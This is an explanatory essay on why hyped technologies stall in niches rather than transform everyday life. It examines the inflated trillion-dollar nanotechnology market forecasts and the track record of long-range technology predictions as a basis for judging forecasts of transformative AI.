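# Why hyped technologies stall in niches, and what that says about forecasts of transformative AI

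## What it means for a technology to transform everyday life or to stall

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). *National Nanotechnology Initiative: Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution* (2000), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, predicted that the field would change how people design and make "almost everything". A quarter of a century later, people seldom use the word "nanotechnology", although some television screens get their colours from nanometre-sized crystals, some Covid-19 vaccines reach cells inside nanometre-sized droplets of fat, and chipmakers routinely work at that scale.

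Whether nanotechnology failed depends on what counts as failure. Someone who counts products with nanometre-sized parts will say it didn't fail, while someone who looks for a second industrial revolution will say it did, and the two can agree on all the facts. The same is true of nuclear power, hydrogen cars and many other technologies that fell short of forecasts, so it helps to define the terms first.

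### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the technologies that go furthest general-purpose technologies. Most sectors of the economy use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further invention in the sectors that use them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) set out these three features, with steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as examples. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, shops and homes came to run on it, generation and transmission improved for decades, and other industries used it to invent new products, from the refrigerator to the computer.

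Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies have each of these features to some degree. When they compared electricity with information technology in the United States, they found that electricity spread more evenly across industries, but the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Deciding which technologies count as general-purpose is a matter of judgement, and some scholars count only two or three since 1770 while others count dozens.

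Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the definition of a general-purpose technology should require large economic effects. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, argue that it should not. If only technologies that transformed the whole economy qualify, researchers cannot ask under what conditions a technology with the right features has that effect. Their example is the laser, which is used in observatories, hospitals and supermarket checkouts and made many new products possible, yet fit into existing ways of working without much upheaval. They also distinguish technologies that might become general-purpose from those that have. Nanotechnology looked early on like a possible general-purpose technology, and hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers have not made fuel cells efficient enough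 to spread through the economy.

### Why useful technologies can arrive "too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's second contribution is a reason why a sound technology may spread slowly or stop. It starts from the third feature. For example, a better chip raises a computer firm's payoff from improving its own design, and a better computer design raises the chipmaker's payoff from improving the chip. If π is the computer firm's profit before research costs, z the quality of the chip and T the level of the firm's own technology, the assumption is that ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, so each extra unit of z makes an extra unit of T worth more.

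That sometimes leads to runaway progress. But the two firms are linked only by trade, so the chip's price has to reward both of them for inventing. If the chipmaker sells at the cost of production, it earns nothing from inventing a better chip, but if it charges more, it takes part of the gain that would have rewarded the computer firm's own inventing.

In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker could spend $6 million developing a better chip, and its customer could spend $4 million on a redesign. Each project would add $10 million to the two companies' combined profits, but a price that makes one project worthwhile for the company funding it can rule out the other. At a price that gives each company half of any gain, the customer would get back $5 million and go ahead with the redesign, but the chipmaker would also get back $5 million, which is less than the chip costs to develop. If the price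 rose enough to give the chipmaker 70 per cent, it would develop the chip, but the customer would get back only $3 million from the redesign and would drop it.

The problem grows when there are many customers. Each firm that invests in using chips enlarges the market for them, which encourages chipmakers to improve them. Every other user benefits without having paid for that investment, so each firm invests less than would be best for all of them. Uncertainty reduces investment further. Computer makers who knew roughly when Intel's next processor would appear, and how fast it would be, could start designing for it in advance. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that when neither supplier nor user can foresee what the other will do, each acts as though the other will make no further advances. Both therefore wait, and investment settles at its lowest level.

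Their model typically has two or more resting points, including one where both sides invest heavily and one where both invest little. The low-investment point plausibly explains how a technology can stall without any technical flaw. For example, nobody buys cars because there are no filling stations, and nobody builds filling stations because there are no cars. Something from outside can break the deadlock. For microelectronics, it may have been the American military, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay for components well beyond what the industry could yet make. The Bell telephone system and IBM were also large private buyers.

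Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed a statistical test of this theory but did not carry it out. Their main result also assumes that a small improvement in quality is worth no more to the supplier than to all its users together, which they defend as the likelier case. The mechanism explains how a good technology could get stuck, but it is not evidence that any particular stuck technology is good.

### Invention, product and diffusion

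Forecasts of technology often fail to distinguish between invention, product and diffusion, which can be decades apart. A technology is invented when it first works, becomes a product when customers can buy and use it, and diffuses as it then spreads among people and firms. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates, Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879 and New York had a large central power station in 1882. But electricity supplied only about 1 per cent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry in 1894, and its spread levelled off around 1929, nearly half a century after the New York station.

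The dates are a little arbitrary. Bekar and colleagues object that a technology of this kind is a growing body of knowledge with no single starting date, and people had been experimenting with electricity for a couple of centuries before Edison. The separation still matters when judging a forecast, because evidence about one event is weak evidence about the next. A laboratory result is evidence about invention, but it provides little evidence about price and even less about whether a hospital or a haulage firm will reorganise itself to use the technology. Complements are the other things a technology needs before it is useful, such as trained staff, filling stations or reorganised work, and their absence usually becomes apparent only during diffusion.

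### Four outcomes, and the difference between a stall and a delay

The spread of a technology usually ends in one of four outcomes. In a transformation, most people or firms use the technology and arrange their lives or work around it. A good test is to imagine taking the technology away. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible when no motivated group could undo it, and note that removing electricity now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale.

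A technology is absorbed when it becomes common inside other products and its own name drops out of use, as has largely happened to nanotechnology. It occupies a niche when it is worth its price for a limited set of uses but most people and firms do without it. It is abandoned when production and use stop, or when only enthusiasts and museums keep them going.

The line between transforming everyday life and stalling in a niche is not sharp, and a technology can cross it in either direction over time. The Victorian steam engine transformed industry and was later confined to specialist uses. The first transistors sold went into hearing aids, a very narrow market, before they were used in radios, televisions and computers. A small early market is therefore poor evidence that the final one will be small. A niche technology can also have wide effects. Very few states own nuclear weapons, but those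 weapons changed war and diplomacy for everyone.

A technology stalls when its spread levels off far below what forecasters expected and shows no sign of resuming. It then either stays in a niche or is abandoned. A delayed technology spreads slowly but later reaches roughly the expected extent. Absorption can look like a stall to anyone who counts only products that carry the technology's name, and nanotechnology can be misjudged this way. Telling a stall from a delay is harder, because the two may look identical while they are happening. In 1894, fifteen years after Edison's bulb, someone surveying American factories would have had decent grounds for calling electric power a niche technology.

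### What transformative AI would have to do

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Readers kept taking the term to mean something milder. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* explains that it reminds people of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which usually means a far smaller change.

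According to Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, world output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It rose to 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000, at least thirty times its level before 1800. Average life expectancy had probably changed by about five years in all the centuries before industry, and it rose by about 36 years afterwards. The early figures are rough estimates, but the contrast is so large that moderate errors would barely affect it. Muehlhauser also grants that the industrial revolution may not have caused everything that followed it.

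Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a much weaker claim than calling it transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list eight general-purpose technologies since 1770: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. The stronger claim has only two precedents in human history, and they find no clear evidence that any single technology produced either of them. They add that AI may be better thought of as a method that yields a cluster of technologies, which would make it more comparable to those precedents. A person can therefore consistently accept that AI will matter as much as electricity and reject the claim that it will be transformative. Evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, such as rapid adoption by firms, gives only limited support to the stronger claim.

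Writers also use the same terms in weaker or different senses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for change on the level of electricity and "radically transformative AI" for change on the level of the industrial revolution. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, want a definition that economists can measure. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), theirs requires productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average or more. If that average were 1 per cent a year, productivity would double in about 70 years at the old pace and in 14 to 23 years at the faster one.

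Most of these definitions depend on what happens in the economy and society, so an AI system could match the best human experts at everything and still fall short of Karnofsky's definition if most of the world went on much as before. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, is explicit about this gap between capability and impact. The three economists asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that AI would amount to what Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and then to work out what would follow. One contributor, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the pace of innovation.

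Forecast dates need the same care. Open Philanthropy once estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that developers would build transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser interprets this to mean that the effects need not have arrived by then, only have become more or less locked in. Such a forecast can come true years before anyone's daily life changes.

### Why failures need successes beside them

The features that stalled technologies have in common can't be treated as warning signs without checking whether successful technologies had them too. Electricity succeeded even though it needed costly new wiring in homes and factories. If it had stalled, historians would now cite the wiring as the obvious reason.

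Data on stalled technologies alone cannot show whether a feature predicts a stall. Suppose nine out of ten stalled technologies had needed expensive new infrastructure. If nine out of ten successful ones had needed it too, learning that a new technology needs such infrastructure should not change anyone's estimate of its chances. If only three out of ten successful ones had needed it, the same discovery should triple the estimated odds of a stall.

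It is therefore useful to compare pairs of technologies, one that stalled at an obstacle and one that got past the same obstacle. These comparisons are limited because any two technologies differ in dozens of ways, and whoever picks them already knows which one succeeded. A success can show that an obstacle can be overcome, and a pair can suggest what made the difference, but a handful of pairs is not enough to estimate the probability of overcoming it.

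Someone judging a forecast can then ask several questions. What exactly does the forecast count, and how often have similar long-range forecasts come true? Is there a known way to build the promised technology? Does it get cheaper as manufacturers build more of it? What would people use instead, and what side effects or laws might keep it out of ordinary use? Does it work reliably outside demonstrations? If it is spreading slowly, has it stalled, or is it only delayed?

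## Checking what a forecast counts: the trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

At the start of the century, the US National Science Foundation published the best-known forecast about nanotechnology, which was that it would be worth $1 trillion a year and employ 2 million people by 2015. The agency later announced that the market had reached $1 trillion two years early. At about the same time, investors were closing funds they had set up to profit from nanotechnology. Both could happen because the $1 trillion was the full price of every product with some nanotechnology in it, and very little of that money went to companies that made anything nanometre-sized.

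### Where the trillion dollars came from

The estimate came out of a workshop that the foundation held in 2000 and was published in March 2001 in a report, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, a paper from the same period, explains the basis for the estimate. The forecasters used information from industry to estimate that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion worth of products in 10 to 15 years. To estimate the number of jobs, they assumed that each worker produces $500,000 a year, so $1 trillion of output would take 2 million workers.

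"Affect" is a loose condition, met both by a computer that could not run without nanometre-scale parts and by trousers with a stain-resistant finish. People who repeated the number tended to leave the condition out. The news site Nanowerk complains in *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* that the trillion dollars turned up in articles, business plans and funding applications as the size of "the nanotechnology market". The consultancy Cientifica repeated the forecast in a white paper but gave the number of workers as 200 million, a hundred times the original figure.

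The jobs forecast is probably not a second prediction that can be checked separately from the market forecast. Slides by Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, give later versions of both numbers (Roco 2011). They show $400 billion and 800,000 workers for the United States in 2015, and $3 trillion and 6 million workers for the world in 2020. Each pair works out at exactly $500,000 per worker. The estimates for 2008, about $200 billion of products and 400,000 workers worldwide, have the same ratio.

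Taken at face value, the 2008 figure of 400,000 workers was a fifth of the number forecast for 2015. Officials reported growth of about 25 per cent a year from 2000 to 2008, and seven more years at that rate would have brought the total to 1.9 million, close to the forecast. Growth then fell by more than half in the financial crisis of 2009. But if the 2008 figure came from dividing sales by $500,000, it was not a count of people, and a 2015 figure calculated the same way would only have repeated the sales estimate in another unit, even if it had matched the forecast exactly.

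### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The forecast accompanied a new government programme. Roco proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the White House in March 1999, President Clinton announced it in January 2000, and it began work in the 2001 budget year.

The initiative defines nanotechnology as work at the usual scale of 1 to 100 nanometres that exploits properties a material lacks in bulk. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives the example of gold, which hardly reacts with anything as a bar but is a strong catalyst as nanoparticles. Market researchers often dropped the requirement for new properties and went by size alone. By that measure, the whole semiconductor industry began to count as nanotechnology when the features on its chips shrank below 100 nanometres, even though chipmakers had been shrinking them for decades.

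The initiative has no budget of its own. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) explains that officials add up what the participating agencies, then 27, spend on research that they class as nanotechnology. Researchers had an incentive to describe their work that way, and the magazine noted that the habit of packaging ideas to fit the prefix "nano" had only recently slowed. The total therefore includes some research that agencies would have funded under another name.

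By that method, the United States has spent or requested nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the request for 2026, according to *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* by Harper, a former nanotechnology consultant. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* described that year's request of $2.2 billion as a record. The initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* gives a request of $1.45 billion, about a third less. Since these are sums across agencies, the fall could as easily reflect cuts to research in general, or changes in what agencies class as nanotechnology, as a loss of interest in the field.

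### Counting the ingredient or the whole product

Lux Research, which sells market analysis, expected sales of nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes and nanoparticles, to grow from $413 million in 2005 to about $3.6 billion in 2010. It put the whole "nanotechnology impact" for 2010 at roughly $1.5 trillion, around 400 times as much, because that figure includes the full price of every product that contains a nanomaterial. In Lux's own example, one component containing nanoparticles added the value of every Chevrolet Impala to the total. Cientifica counted the same way and admitted in its text that a $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial adds $100 to the total.

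Suppose a carmaker sells a $30,000 car with a $20 scratch-resistant coating that contains nanoparticles. A count of coatings includes $20, while a count of "nano-enabled" products includes the full $30,000, which is 1,500 times as much. If the company sells 100,000 of these cars a year, the first count comes to $2 million and the second to $3 billion. At $500,000 in sales per worker, that is four jobs in the first count and 6,000 in the second, although nearly all of those 6,000 people would still be building the car if the coating didn't exist.

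If the company had sold the same number of cars the year before with ordinary paint, the nano-enabled market would have grown by $3 billion in a year while the car industry barely changed. Growth in the broad count can therefore mislead as badly as its level does.

The coating's value depends on what drivers would pay to avoid the scratches, which neither $20 nor $30,000 measures. If they would pay $100, the coating creates $80 of value beyond its cost, the figure an economist would want. The ingredient's price can also be much too low. If Cientifica's $100 drug doesn't work without its 10 cents of nanomaterial, then 10 cents badly understates the nanomaterial's contribution. But $100 is far too high if an older version of the drug works almost as well. A proper measure requires estimating what people would lose without the component in each product, which takes much more work than adding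 up prices.

Forecast totals for 2015 varied widely. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) welcomed the market report with the lowest total as more honest than the others.

| Forecast for 2015 | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Nanotechnology: A Realistic Market Assessment* | Nanomaterials, tools and devices | $26 billion |
| National Science Foundation | Products that nanotechnology affects | $1,000 billion |
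| Cientifica, without semiconductors | Whole products | $1,500 billion |
| Cientifica, with semiconductors | Whole products | $2,950 billion |

The highest of these is more than 100 times the lowest. Including semiconductors adds $1,450 billion, more than the foundation's entire forecast. Narrow counts are also inconsistent. The report behind the $26 billion figure put nanomaterial sales at $9 billion in 2009, whereas Lux had expected only $3.6 billion in 2010, so the two firms cannot have been counting the same materials.

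The announcement that the forecast had come true used the broad count. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a Lux survey found that revenue from nano-enabled products more than doubled from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012, then passed $1 trillion in 2013. The National Science Foundation and the initiative's coordination office paid for part of the survey, and the foundation then publicised the result as a vindication. Their involvement doesn't make the survey wrong, and its measure is reasonably close to the original "products affected". But the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from new products and how much from old products with a new ingredient.

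Counting broadly did not guarantee success either. Lux had forecast about $1,500 billion for 2010, but its later survey found less than a quarter of that. The survey covered what Lux called "emerging" nanotechnology, so the gap may come from a bad forecast, a narrower definition or both. An outsider can't tell which, and the successful forecast has the same problem. A forecast is testable only if the forecasters say beforehand which products count and what total would show they were wrong.

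### Measuring breadth with patents

Some economists used patents, rather than market totals, to study whether nanotechnology had the features of a general-purpose technology. Each patent lists earlier inventions that it builds on, so if patents in many different fields cite an invention, that is some evidence that it is useful in those fields.

The generality index puts a number on this. For a patent *i*, let s<sub>ij</sub> be the share of its later citations that come from field *j*. The index is

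G<sub>i</sub> = 1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ij</sub>²

If every citation to a patent comes from one field, that field's share is 1 and the index is 0. If the citations divide equally among four fields, each share is 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25 and the index is 0.75. If 90 per cent come from one field and 10 per cent from another, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, and the index is only 0.18, even though two fields cite the patent.

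*Assessing the nature of nanotechnology* (Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham, 2007) applied the index to American patents from 1990 to 1993. It compared nanotechnology with computers, which economists usually accept as a general-purpose technology, and with drugs, which they do not. When patents were divided into fields using the US patent office's classes, nanotechnology and computers both averaged about 0.61, and drugs averaged about 0.39. With the international classes, nanotechnology still averaged about 0.61, but computers fell to about 0.42. Whether nanotechnology appeared broader than computing therefore depended on the classification used. The sample was also small, at 287 to 411 nanotechnology patents a year.

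*Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology* (Graham and Iacopetta, 2014), a larger study, reached a stronger conclusion. It used patents from 1975 to 2006 and three definitions of a nanotechnology patent, and found nanotechnology significantly more general than information technology. In the 2008 working paper of the same title, average generality scores for patents issued from 1991 to 1995 were 0.55 for nanotechnology, 0.48 for information technology and 0.41 for all patents. Software patents, a narrower group within information technology, averaged 0.56, so nanotechnology did not score higher than the most general part of computing.

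Nanotechnology therefore passed a reasonable test of breadth, but the index uses only each field's share of citations, not the number of citations. A patent cited evenly across five fields scores 0.8 whether it has ten citations or ten thousand. Someone reading these results in 2008 might have expected nanotechnology to spread as computers had. Graham and Iacopetta were aware of the index's limitation, so they also calculated what fraction of new patents in each of 424 patent classes cited at least one nanotechnology patent. Even in the classes near the top of the ranking, the fraction was only 7 to 9 per cent in 2002–2005. It was between 50 and 80 per cent for information technology, and 20 to 25 per cent for combustion engines, which they had picked as an example of a technology tied mainly to one industry.

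So inventors in many fields drew on nanotechnology, but only a few in each field did. Graham and Iacopetta calculated that nanotechnology would need more than half a century to reach the level of information technology if the trend stayed linear. They thought it might well speed up, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, and they expected a continued rise to show up soon in productivity and investment figures.

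Even heavy citation would not have shown that people were using nanotechnology. A citation records that an inventor or patent examiner saw a connection with earlier work. It does not show that anyone manufactured the invention, and many patents never lead to a product. Youtie and her co-authors themselves acknowledged that a technology with uses in many sectors will not spread through them unless it becomes cheap enough and other people develop the complements it needs.

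Electricity is an awkward case for the method. It is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, yet Moser and Nicholas, whose work Youtie and colleagues describe, found that electrical patents from the 1920s scored lower than chemical and mechanical ones. Youtie and colleagues suspect that the index gives higher scores to fields close to basic science, whatever their economic effect. If so, nanotechnology's high scores may partly reflect how much of it consists of chemistry and materials science.

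Steel, like nanotechnology, was built into other industries' products. According to Graham and Iacopetta's working paper, Britain, France, Germany and Belgium together produced about 125,000 tons of steel in 1861 and 32 million tons in 1913, roughly 250 times as much. Tonnage alone was enough to show that steel mattered, without a count of the value of ships and buildings. An ingredient in other products can therefore transform an economy. Nanotechnology has no equivalent of tonnage because it is a range of sizes that covers many unrelated materials, which is one reason forecasters used the price of finished products instead.

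### What people bought, and what investors lost

Some nanotechnology did reach a mass market. Quantum dots, used in some television screens, are crystals typically 1 to 10 nanometres across. Larger dots glow red and smaller ones of the same material glow blue, so manufacturers can tune the colour by controlling how large the crystals grow. Television makers sell the sets under names such as QLED and Triluminos, which do not mention nanotechnology. Moungi Bawendi, Louis Brus and Alexei Ekimov shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering quantum dots and working out how to make them.

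Lipid nanoparticles are the fat droplets that carry genetic instructions, in the form of RNA, in some Covid-19 vaccines. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* cites a 2016 scientific review that already listed them among the most common ways of delivering RNA inside the body. The pandemic brought the droplets to billions of people, but researchers had already developed the method for other purposes, so vaccine makers could adapt it quickly.

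Investors who bought "nanotechnology" shares did badly in the same years. According to Time, there were about 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups in 2005, half of them in the United States, and venture capitalists had put more than $1 billion into the field since 2000. Ten years later, shares in Harris & Harris and Arrowhead Research, two companies that let the public invest in a range of nanotechnology firms, traded at less than a tenth of their peaks. Invesco closed its Lux Nanotech fund in 2014, after the fund lagged the American stock market in seven of the previous eight years. Many surviving firms dropped "nano" from their names or started calling themselves materials, semiconductor or drug companies.

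Part of the problem was that most uses of nanotechnology took much longer to find a market than the five to seven years that many venture funds last, according to *Time*. Harper, who founded Cientifica and sold advice to these investors, recalls that they were also trying to buy into an industry when the field was a collection of techniques for customers who had little in common.

His examples of success and failure support that. NanoSight, which he co-founded, sold instruments for seeing and measuring nanoparticles in liquid. It had asked its first investors for only £350,000, and its technology ended up in a larger instrument maker's product range. NanoInk used a more ambitious method, depositing molecules on a surface with a tip like a microscopic pen. The science was sound, but too few customers needed it urgently, and the company failed. Oxford Nanopore reads DNA by passing it through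 nanometre-sized holes, and its customers think of it as a sequencing company.

### Absorption or failure

Harper concludes that nanotechnology did not fail. He says the investment bubble burst and the label faded, while the useful parts became tools, materials and processes in other industries. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he spent years promoting the field and his firm published the $2.95 trillion forecast. But he is frank about the companies that lost money, and quantum dots and lipid nanoparticles are good evidence for his case. Both are very widely used and depend on properties that exist only at the nanoscale, yet hardly anyone who uses them calls them nanotechnology.

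People who say nanotechnology failed can point to what its promoters promised. When Clinton announced the initiative, he spoke of computers the size of a teardrop with the power of the fastest supercomputers of the day, and the White House expected a new industrial revolution. Many members of the public pictured molecular assemblers, which nobody has built. Better screens and drug delivery are real improvements, but they came from existing industries and did not reorganise those industries or their customers' lives, so anyone who had planned around a second industrial revolution would have planned badly.

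Absorption is still the better description of where the technology went, as long as the word isn't used to count a missed forecast as correct. But the same argument can be used to credit nanotechnology with too much. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* counts CRISPR, a method of editing genes with a protein borrowed from bacteria, among the technologies that nanotechnology made possible. Most of the machinery in living cells is nanometres across. If that is enough to qualify, much of biology and chemistry is nanotechnology, and no forecast about the field could have failed. Defenders who claim such technologies for the field after the event are making the same mistake as the analysts who counted whole cars.

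It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened if nobody had grouped the research together and called it nanotechnology. A good deal of it was already under way. In Graham and Iacopetta's combined data, the US patent office issued about 12,000 nanotechnology patents between 1976 and 2000, before the initiative had spent any significant money, and about 9,000 in the following five years. Chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to make smaller transistors with or without a national programme. Physics Today concluded in 2013 that it was hard to separate the advances the initiative caused from those that would have come anyway.

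The programme's effect is easier to see in laboratories and institutions than in shops. By 2013 it had nearly 100 research centres at universities and national laboratories, and many American universities had started courses in the field. Cyrus Mody, a historian of science, told the magazine that the Environmental Protection Agency might never have built up its group of nanoscience researchers if the initiative had not shown agencies where their interests overlapped. Harper also cites work on standards. An international committee formed in 2005 has published 118 of them, on subjects including terminology and how to test materials. Without agreed tests, a factory cannot easily compare two suppliers who both claim to sell the same nanoparticles, so testing standards probably helped some products reach the market.

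By 2013 the label was becoming unhelpful even to the government. Thomas Kalil, a White House technology official who had worked on the initiative from the start, said that nanotechnology had become too broad a category for close collaboration, and agencies had begun to organise some of their work around narrower goals such as solar energy and sensors. It is difficult to test whether a country without such a programme would have ended up with fewer useful products, because about 60 countries started one within a few years of the American one, leaving few if any large research economies without one to use as a comparison.

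## Checking how often long-range technology forecasts come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurology. It drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded, and listed 100 technical innovations that the two men thought very likely before the end of the century. A long list with a single deadline is easier to check than a market total like the nanotechnology forecast. About 45 per cent of the forecasts on the list came true, which gives a rough base rate (the share of comparable past forecasts that came true).

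### The hundred forecasts of 1967

The figure comes from Richard Albright, who recruited eight judges with experience in a range of sciences and published their verdicts in 2002. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges worked independently and graded each forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the forecast had not come true but still might, a 4 meant it was a plain mistake, and a 5 meant the judges could not understand why Kahn and Wiener had made it. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

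The judges gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts received at home, and lasers with many applications. They gave their worst to two forecasts of human hibernation (one for hours or days, the other for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence. Three of the four best forecasts concern computing or communications, and none of the four worst does. This suggests that forecasts in those fields may be more reliable, but eight items out of 100 are too few to show that they generally are.

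Averaging the grades made the test stricter than it looks. If seven judges thought a forecast had come true and gave it a 2, but the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. A forecast could still pass despite a 5 from one judge if three others gave it a 1 and four gave it a 2, because the average was then exactly 2. Muehlhauser notes that averaging grades of this kind is technically improper, but he doubts that it changed the overall result much.

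Late innovations also count as failures in the 45 per cent figure, because an average grade of 3 missed the cutoff just as a 5 did. That is fair for forecasts with a deadline, but it means that not all of the other 55 per cent stalled. Some of the successes, such as the laser, did not transform everyday life, so the share of these innovations that did must be lower than 45 per cent.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that "a responsible opinion" could be found that each item was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were far too confident. They may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps between 65 and 90 per cent. But even if 90 innovations each had a 65 per cent chance, about 58 should have arrived.

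Muehlhauser leans towards thinking that Kahn and Wiener expected nine-tenths of their 100 predictions to come true, though he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting that of such radical predictions. His reason is the next list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the original 100 more than an 83 per cent chance. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

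It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a good score. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same innovations were, so there is nothing to compare it with. Many items were also vague, and the judges split over ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", though they largely agreed about satellite broadcasts.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions about technology, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds it found. The table shows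 results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a harsher calculation from the same counts.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share correct, counting ambiguous cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

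In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did much worse on the predictions that Arb's scorers rated as difficult, with 1 right and 16 wrong. Asimov had 10 right and 11 wrong in that group, and Clarke had 14 right and 10 wrong. Both did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest. Hindsight may have helped them, because the top difficulty rating was "prescient", a word people seldom apply to a prediction that failed.

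Karnofsky concludes that the three writers were mediocre but not hopeless. In his view, people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right, but sometimes state them so confidently that they look foolish afterwards. Kahn and Wiener fit that description well. Karnofsky has a stake in the question, because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a terrible record for futurists would count against that argument.

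Professional futurists can score far worse when their predictions are graded strictly. Some admirers of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers and medicine, credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". But only 4 of 59 predictions on a similar list, or 7 per cent, came true as written and when promised. By the same standard, Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future of business, scores 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scores 3 per cent for roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*.

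### Why the scores differ so much

Vague wording gives graders a lot of discretion. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the person who collected Arb's data agreed that most entries were extremely far from the clearly worded questions forecasters use today. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong because the passage was about ordinary people retiring to the moon. A commenter pointed out that the first satellite flew eight years later. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then changed it to ambiguous after the commenter objected, though the commenter still considered it a complete miss.

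Each of these disputes changes Heinlein's score by less than two percentage points, but a grader who is consistently lenient or consistently strict will change it much more. Arb accepted at least one statement that something "may well" happen, which a strict grader would exclude because it could never be false.

The result also depends on how the grades are combined. In 2020 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky's figure of 52 per cent flatly false is a share of all the individual grades. If the grades for each prediction are averaged first, 32 of the 105 come out close to "false" and only 3 close to "true", with most of the rest in the middle. These averages could be used to defend Kurzweil, because only 32 predictions were close to "false", or to attack him, because so few were close to "true".

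The choice of forecasters may matter most. Kurzweil, Dixon and Kaku all appear on Wikipedia's list of futurists, which favours people who make sweeping claims about many fields. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of nine predictions right by the same strict standard. But he was writing about his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead, and his predictions were scored because he already had a reputation for being right. Even Karnofsky's method may not have avoided selection bias. Another commenter on his post argued that science fiction set in a future that now looks absurd is less likely to become a classic, so famous authors may be better forecasters than average.

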